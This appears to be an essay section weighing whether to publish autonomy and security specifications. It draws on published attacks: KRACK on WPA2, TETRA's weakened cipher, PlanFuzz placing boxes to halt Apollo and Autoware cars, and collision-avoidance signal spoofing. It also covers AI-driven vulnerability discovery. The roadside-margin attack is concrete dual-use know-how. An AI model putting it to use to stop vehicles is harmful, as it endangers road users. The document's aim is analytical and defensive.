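WPA2 protects Wi-Fi networks. Its underlying standard dates from 2004, and in 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof of its handshake, the exchange of four messages in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could nevertheless decrypt traffic. They called the method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK:

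1. The router sends the third message. The device installs the key and numbers its encrypted packets from 1.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from 1 again.
4. It now encrypts new packets with a key and numbers that it has already used.

The key and the packet number together produce a stream of bits $K$, and the device combines this with the packet $P$ to get the encrypted packet $C = P \oplus K$, where $\oplus$ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If two packets share the same $K$, then

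$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

An attacker who can guess one of the packets can therefore work out the other without ever learning the key.

The 2005 theorem remained true, because the key stayed secret. But its model did not include installing the key, and its specification omitted the property that a device never uses the same key and packet number twice. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof of the patched protocol that includes key installation.

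Vanhoef has said that he found the flaw when he was supposed to be finishing another paper. He was rereading the code of OpenBSD, an open source operating system, which he had read many times before. He noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The standard had been available for 13 years before a specialist noticed the problem, and he did so while reading code.

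### TETRA and its secret algorithms

Police forces, emergency services and railways in many countries use TETRA radios. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard from 1995 but gave the encryption algorithms only to manufacturers who promised to keep them secret. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a radio and announced its findings in 2023.

One of the algorithms, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits. This reduces the number of possible keys from about $10^{24}$ to 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. ETSI replied that export rules had determined the algorithm's strength when it was designed. If so, the designers knew about the weakness, and keeping the algorithm secret mainly prevented customers from learning about it. ETSI has since published the algorithms.

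Unlike the flaws in the other cases, this one did not surprise the designers. A comparable case in autonomy logic would be a manufacturer that knows its cars follow too closely on wet roads but does not publish the following-distance parameter. If the parameter were public, a reader could find the flaw in an afternoon.

### What can be inferred from these cases

| System | What was public | Why the reviewers looked | Time from publication to finding |
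|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | A paper with hand-written proofs | They had a new way of modelling traffic and wanted to try it | About 4 years |
| Swiss Post | Source code | The system was about to go into use, and a public test was under way | 33 days |
| TLS 1.3 | Every draft | The IETF wanted analysis before release | Months |
| WPA2 | The standard and a proof | Vanhoef was checking code for another paper | 13 years |
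| TETRA | The standard without its algorithms | A grant paid them to examine it | More than 25 years |

Publication alone does not ensure fast repair, since WPA2 was open and its repair still took 13 years. Swiss Post and TLS 1.3 also had a deadline, an invitation to reviewers, and specialists who already knew what kind of mistake to look for. More than 3,000 people joined the Swiss test, but a handful of cryptographers found the flaws in the election proofs. These five cases are also a poor sample for judging whether openness speeds repair, because they became well known through their flaws.

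Counting known flaws can make the worse system look better. Suppose an open system has 20 flaws and outsiders find half of them, while a closed system has 100 and outsiders find 5%. The open system then has ten known flaws and the closed one has five, even though the closed system has five times as many in total. No flaws in TETRA's secret TEA1 encryption algorithm were publicly known until someone reverse-engineered a radio.

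Open systems also receive uneven attention. OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web used for encryption, contained the Heartbleed bug for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but the project had very little money and few people working on it. Reviewers who find no problems also tend not to publish, so a lack of published criticism could mean that experts checked a specification and were satisfied, or that none has read it.

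Researchers have compared open and closed software more systematically. Schryen (2011) studied the reported vulnerabilities of 17 widely used programs and found no significant difference in severity between the open and closed programs. How well vendors repaired their software depended more on their policies than on whether the code was open. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that open-source vendors released patches faster. Both studies used known vulnerabilities, so neither could measure how many remained undiscovered. There seems to be no comparable study of formal specifications, let alone those for autonomy logic.

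Publication can let outsiders find errors that the developers and their auditors missed, as happened with RSS and Swiss Post. How often this happens depends on whether people with the right skills have a reason to examine the published material.

### Can AI make outside review cheap?

The RSS review took months of work partly because automatic tools could not do the job. The Event-B study cites an earlier attempt that showed how hard it is to check RSS with such tools. People had to guide the prover, and language models can now do some of that work. Antithesis, for example, had a language model write formal models of two production Raft libraries and prove them correct.

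AI has also become good at finding faults in published code. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. AISLE, a security company that uses AI, says it found all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in a January 2026 release. Anthropic and AISLE had an interest in publicising these results, but the software's developers confirmed the bugs. Many experts had already studied Firefox and OpenSSL, so less popular programs probably have more undiscovered bugs.

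Reports that take little effort to write can also overwhelm the people who receive them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026 because of a flood of worthless ones, many of them written with AI. Formal methods offer a partial remedy, since a reviewer can attach evidence that a computer can check. Lewis, Pereira and Teague did this without AI in 2019. Their *Cheating proof transcripts* provided false election proofs so that anyone with the Swiss source code could see the system accept them. A reviewer could similarly provide a counterexample to a driving rule, which the developer would only need to run.

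A requirement that nobody has written down is harder for AI to find. A browser crash is obviously a bug, whereas the WPA2 proof met every property its authors had stated. A language model could suggest missing properties, and an expert could quickly reject the bad suggestions. A good test of this ability would use new specifications from which experts have deliberately left out properties, rather than WPA2, because current models have almost certainly read about KRACK. Even the best models in Ye and colleagues' comparison captured the meaning of only about half of the requirements they translated, which gives some reason for caution.

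For RSS, a model could still save a lot of work. If it reduced three person-months to a few days, a university group could check each new version of a driving specification, including those too obscure to attract a reviewer today. Someone would still have to compare the formal model with the published text, as Crisafulli and colleagues did when they separated the response time from the length of a step. The manufacturer would also have to publish its parameters and read what the reviewers send.

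## The risks of publishing a specification

A manufacturer that publishes its parameters for reviewers also gives them to people who want to stop its cars. Competitors can copy published rules, lawyers can quote them in court, and customers can mistake a proof about a model for a guarantee about the product.

### Stopping a car on an empty road

Many safety rules specify when a car must brake or stop, so anyone who knows the exact rule can work out how to trigger it. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They assumed an attacker who cannot tamper with the software or sensors and can only place ordinary things near the road, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or a car that obeys the traffic rules.

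One weakness comes from a safety margin. When Apollo checks whether a lane is free, it keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object, even one outside the lane. Some urban lanes are only 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands just outside each edge, the software counts

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

as usable. Its default car is 2.11 metres wide, so it treats the empty lane as blocked and the car stops permanently. Autoware's margin is 1.2 metres, which makes much wider roads vulnerable too.

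The team built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such cases automatically. The property to test is

$$\textit{SafeToDrive} \rightarrow \neg\textit{Stop}.$$

No official document defines when it is safe to drive on, so Wan and colleagues wrote conditions for eight driving situations, based on common driving norms. For example, a car following its lane should not stop if every stationary object is off the road. PlanFuzz then searches for a violation:

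1. It adds random objects to a simulated traffic scene and moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted position.
2. It runs the planning software and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop, for instance by comparing the free width with the width the car needs.
3. It keeps the scenes that came closest, varies and combines their objects, and tries again.

PlanFuzz found nine weaknesses, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. To test one of the Autoware weaknesses on real sensor data, the researchers drove a car by hand between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park. The planning software returned a decision to stop for every frame of the recording.

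One of the nine was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from overcautious margins or logic and are hard to repair, because a smaller margin might let the car hit something. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, but did not design one.

PlanFuzz uses the planner's source code to measure how close each test comes to making the vehicle stop. With random sampling instead, it still found all nine weaknesses, but took 208 seconds on average rather than 46, so access to the code helped less than one might expect. But even random sampling needs a working copy of the planner, which an attacker is unlikely to have for a commercial robotaxi. Without one, the attacker would have to experiment with boxes in real streets, which is slow and conspicuous. Publishing the margin would make most of those experiments unnecessary.

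### False alarms in the cockpit

Aircraft collision avoidance has a similar weakness, because it relies on unauthenticated radio signals and pilots must follow its instructions promptly. In *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) simulated attacks on the official code of the ACAS X standard, using 6,000 real flight paths. The attacker triggered an alert in 44% of the runs, and in 79% when the aircraft was at a lower altitude. On average the aircraft moved 590 feet from its original path, but the attacker could not steer it at will. The team also used the simulator to identify where around airports attacks are most likely to work, which helps authorities plan their defences.

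In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) described wireless attacks on TCAS, the system that ACAS X is meant to replace. They reported two flaws to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), airlines can remove one flaw by upgrading equipment, but the other has no mitigation. CISA considers attacks outside a laboratory unlikely.

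Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Unknown Target*. They argue that a series of false alerts near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 1 March 2025 fits a deliberate attack. They also cite a congressional committee's letter, which says that a Federal Aviation Administration analysis blamed counter-drone equipment the Secret Service was using nearby. That explanation involves no attacker, so the incident is weak evidence that anyone has deliberately attacked TCAS. It does suggest that stray signals can disrupt real flights, since the alerts went on for three hours and three aircraft broke off their landings.

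The flaw is that the signal format has no authentication. Secrecy could not have fixed this, because equipment from different manufacturers has to exchange these signals, so many engineers must know the format.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle does and does not cover

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, and to make its security depend only on the key. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* traces the debate about open and closed systems back to this advice, which is the usual reply to people who want to keep a design secret.

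Part of the advice applies to driving. A company should assume that attackers will learn its rules, because anyone can watch its cars. But Kerckhoffs could rely on a key that its owner can change after a leak, and a company cannot change a car's duty to stop for a person. Anyone can halt a driverless car by standing in front of it, and removing this weakness would make the car far more dangerous.

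Parameters also make poor keys. A modern cryptographic key has at least $2^{128}$ possible values, while a side margin between 0 and 1.5 metres, in steps of 10 centimetres, has 16. Someone could find the right one through repeated tests with a box.

The remaining defence is to limit the harm from a needless stop, for example by having a person take over remotely, but this does not always work. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come. The passenger lost more than ten minutes.

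### People who take advantage of cautious cars

Ordinary road users have much weaker motives than attackers but are far more numerous. Wan and colleagues cite press reports from 2016 to 2019 in which Waymo, Volvo and Uber said that human drivers "bullied" their cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers did not let them go. Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

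Those people did not need a published specification, because they had learned from watching the cars or guessed that a company would rather have its car wait than hit someone. The companies' reports do not include how often this happened, so they show that the problem exists but not how serious it is.

Publishing a rule could still make matters somewhat worse by removing drivers' doubt about what the car will do. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi today takes a small risk that it will not brake in time. If the company publishes a rule that the car always makes room, the driver can count on the car to brake. Most drivers would never read the rule, but they might hear about it. Publishing the rule would also let a traffic authority notice that the cars are too timid at stop signs and ask for a change.

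### Copying and lawsuits

When Mobileye published RSS, it invited competitors to adopt the model. In March 2019 the chip-maker Nvidia announced Safety Force Field, its own model for avoiding collisions, and Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, publicly accused Nvidia of copying. In Mobileye's *Innovation requires originality*, he wrote that the company had shared all the mathematics because it believed the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary". According to Calcalist's *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, he also claimed that Nvidia had approached Mobileye about working together in 2018 and then backed out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the two companies had the same goal but different approaches.

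Similar formulas would be weak evidence of copying, because braking distances follow from physics. The condition that Platzer and Quesel proved for trains in 2009 already has the same form as the stopping distance in RSS. Mobileye also gained from publishing. It said that Baidu and the car-parts maker Valeo had signed on to RSS by then, and that a Chinese standards body had approved a group to turn it into a standard. A company that wants to keep commercial rights can apply for a patent before it publishes. The dispute suggests that a company that publishes its rules risks losing credit for them, and perhaps control of the eventual standard, but the rules are only a small part of building a driverless car.

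Lawsuits may worry companies more. Suppose a manufacturer publishes its assumption that the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and one of its cars then hits a vehicle that braked at 10 m/s². The victim's lawyer can point out that the company chose 8, knew that some cars brake harder, and could have prevented the crash with a gap 11 metres longer. The lawyer's case is even easier to make if the car broke the company's published rule.

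Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, at least in the United States, where each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. A court might well take a worse view of a number the company had hidden. But demanding documents is expensive, and a victim with a small claim may be unable to afford it, so publication would probably lead to more claims. It would also let people object to the number before anyone was hurt. If a regulator had approved the number after public debate, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, the manufacturer could cite that approval in its defence.

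### Proofs that customers take for guarantees

A published proof can lead to the headline "proved safe", and few customers will read the proof's assumptions. Certificates can mislead in the same way, as Swiss Post's did.

Advertising a proof can also discourage repairs. Anderson reports that security vendors often keep quiet about flaws, partly because a repair might undermine earlier claims of absolute protection. After he and his colleagues published some attacks, the vendors assured their customers that the attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing. A carmaker that sold its cars as mathematically safe would have a similar reason to play down a counterexample.

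The developer can remedy this by stating the assumptions beside the theorem, naming the software versions it covers and keeping a public list of known errors, which RSS still lacks. The developer should also summarise the result honestly, in a statement such as "If our sensors are right and the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², our planning model will not hit it." Marketing departments probably avoid such statements because "proved safe" is a better slogan.

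### When openness helps both sides equally

Openness helps attackers find faults, but it also helps defenders find and repair them. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel out under certain assumptions. His later paper explains the argument with a model of how software improves through testing.

Suppose that testers come across fault $i$ at a rate $E_i$. The chance that it is still undiscovered after $t$ hours of testing is $e^{-E_i t}$, so the easy faults disappear first. In a large program with many faults, the rate at which the next tester runs into a failure then falls roughly as

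$$\frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. If $K$ is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will take about another 10,000 hours to reveal its next fault.

Now suppose that withholding the source code makes faults $\lambda$ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, so let $\lambda$ be 4. If the program is open and the defenders test it for 10,000 hours, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault. If neither side has the source code, the defenders' 10,000 hours of testing find only as many faults as 2,500 hours would with it. The next fault would then take about 2,500 hours to find with the source code, but the attacker needs four times as long without it, which is again about 10,000 hours.

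The calculation is different for autonomy logic because the developer's own engineers can always see the code. If they do all the testing, their 10,000 hours count in full, and an attacker without the code needs 40,000. Publication would have to attract 30,000 hours of outside review to make up for this. The Isabelle review of RSS took about three person-months, or roughly 500 hours, so publication would have to attract about sixty reviews of that size. Anderson replies that tens of thousands of outside users test commercial software without seeing the code, and their work soon outweighs the insiders' testing, but few driving systems have outside testers on that scale.

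This calculation counts only deliberate attacks. Secrecy does not prevent accidents caused by faults in how a car handles standing water or a stopped school bus, but publishing the rules lets reviewers report such faults so that they can be repaired. The Cruise crash and Waymo's recalls over floods, construction zones and school buses did not involve attackers. As long as most dangerous failures do not involve attackers, the case for publishing driving rules is stronger than Anderson's model alone implies.

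The model also assumes that a program has many independent faults, that people search for them at random, and that developers repair each fault as soon as someone finds it. Anderson lists many ways real systems differ from this model.

A published flaw is more useful to attackers the longer it takes to fix. IBM used to fix faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, according to a study that Anderson cites. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet within weeks or months, whereas airlines have to replace equipment to remove even the repairable TCAS flaw.

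Large numbers of rare faults also favour attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who search for a million hours have only a 0.1% chance of having found the same one. This is a serious problem for a large program, but much less so for a specification of a few pages, which a handful of reviewers can examine completely.

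An attacker who reads one company's rules may also learn something about another's, because the two may have similar faults. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry paid attention to the processors that protect PINs for cash machines. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. In driving software, PlanFuzz likewise found the same kind of excessive margin in Apollo and Autoware, although their designs are quite different.

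### AI and the organisations that closed their code

In 2026 at least two organisations closed their source code because of AI. Cal.com, which makes a scheduling platform, did so in April. The company cited the ability of systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find and exploit flaws quickly, according to OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Its co-founder said it could not risk its customers' data, according to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026). The company kept a separate open version for hobbyists.

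NHS England, which runs England's health service, told its staff to make all source code private by default from 11 May and public only in exceptional cases, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The news service HSJ reports that researchers with access to Mythos had warned NHS England about severe flaws in open-source software it uses. But one of the researchers who found the flaws said closing the code "will not improve security". A critical blog post, *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), adds that others have already copied the code, and that AI tools can analyse compiled programs and probe websites just as well.

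If the last point is right, $\lambda$ has fallen close to 1, and secrecy no longer slows attackers much. With $\lambda$ at 1.2, the outside review needed in the example above drops from 30,000 hours to 2,000. The claim is probably too strong, since source code still contains information that a compiled program does not. It also applies poorly to robotaxis, because their software runs only on the company's own cars and an attacker has no copy to analyse.

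AI more clearly affects how quickly developers must repair the flaws others find. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warns in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that developers will find flaws faster than they can write and release repairs. One response is to give defenders the same tools. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* promises them to maintainers of critical open-source software.

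Self-driving car companies may find the repairs especially hard. A web developer can often correct a faulty line of code in a day, but a carmaker that learns its side margin is too wide must first show that a narrower one is still safe, and may then have to redo proofs and tests. Finding the fault took little effort even before the recent advances. In 2022, PlanFuzz needed less than an hour of preparation by someone who knew the planning code. AI could let people without that expertise do the preparation.

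### Delays, notice periods and partial publication

Coordinated disclosure gives a company an option between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. A reviewer reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed period. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls ninety days the industry standard. The deadline matters because, as Anderson observes, vendors may do little without the threat of publication. It does not guarantee a repair, however, and one vendor spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame. Ninety days should be enough for most cars that receive updates over the air. It is far too short for aircraft equipment, so reviewers and manufacturers would need to agree on temporary protections and a longer period.

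Delayed release means publishing a specification only after the company has replaced it. This offers limited protection because flaws can carry over into later versions. All seven Apollo weaknesses were in both version 3.0 and version 5.0, although the planning software had changed significantly in between, and the researchers confirmed that the weaknesses were still in 6.0. Anyone who studied the retired version would have learned how to stop a current car. It is more useful to delay deployment until reviewers have seen the rules, as was done with TLS 1.3. If the company fears attacks in the meantime, it can begin with reviewers who agree to confidentiality.

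Withholding the parameters hinders reviewers more than attackers. A reviewer who knows that Apollo keeps some distance from roadside objects, but not how much, cannot tell whether a narrow lane will stop the car, whereas an attacker can find out by placing two boxes beside the road. Publishing a range does not solve this. If the company said only that the margin is between 0.35 and 0.5 metres, reviewers and attackers could both calculate that a 2.7-metre lane is too narrow for the car at either value.

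Some details are better candidates for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest detecting attacks from suspicious patterns of roadside objects. A company could publish its rules for stopping and following but keep the detector's settings secret. Unlike the duty to stop for a person, those settings can serve as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the company can change them whenever somebody works them out.
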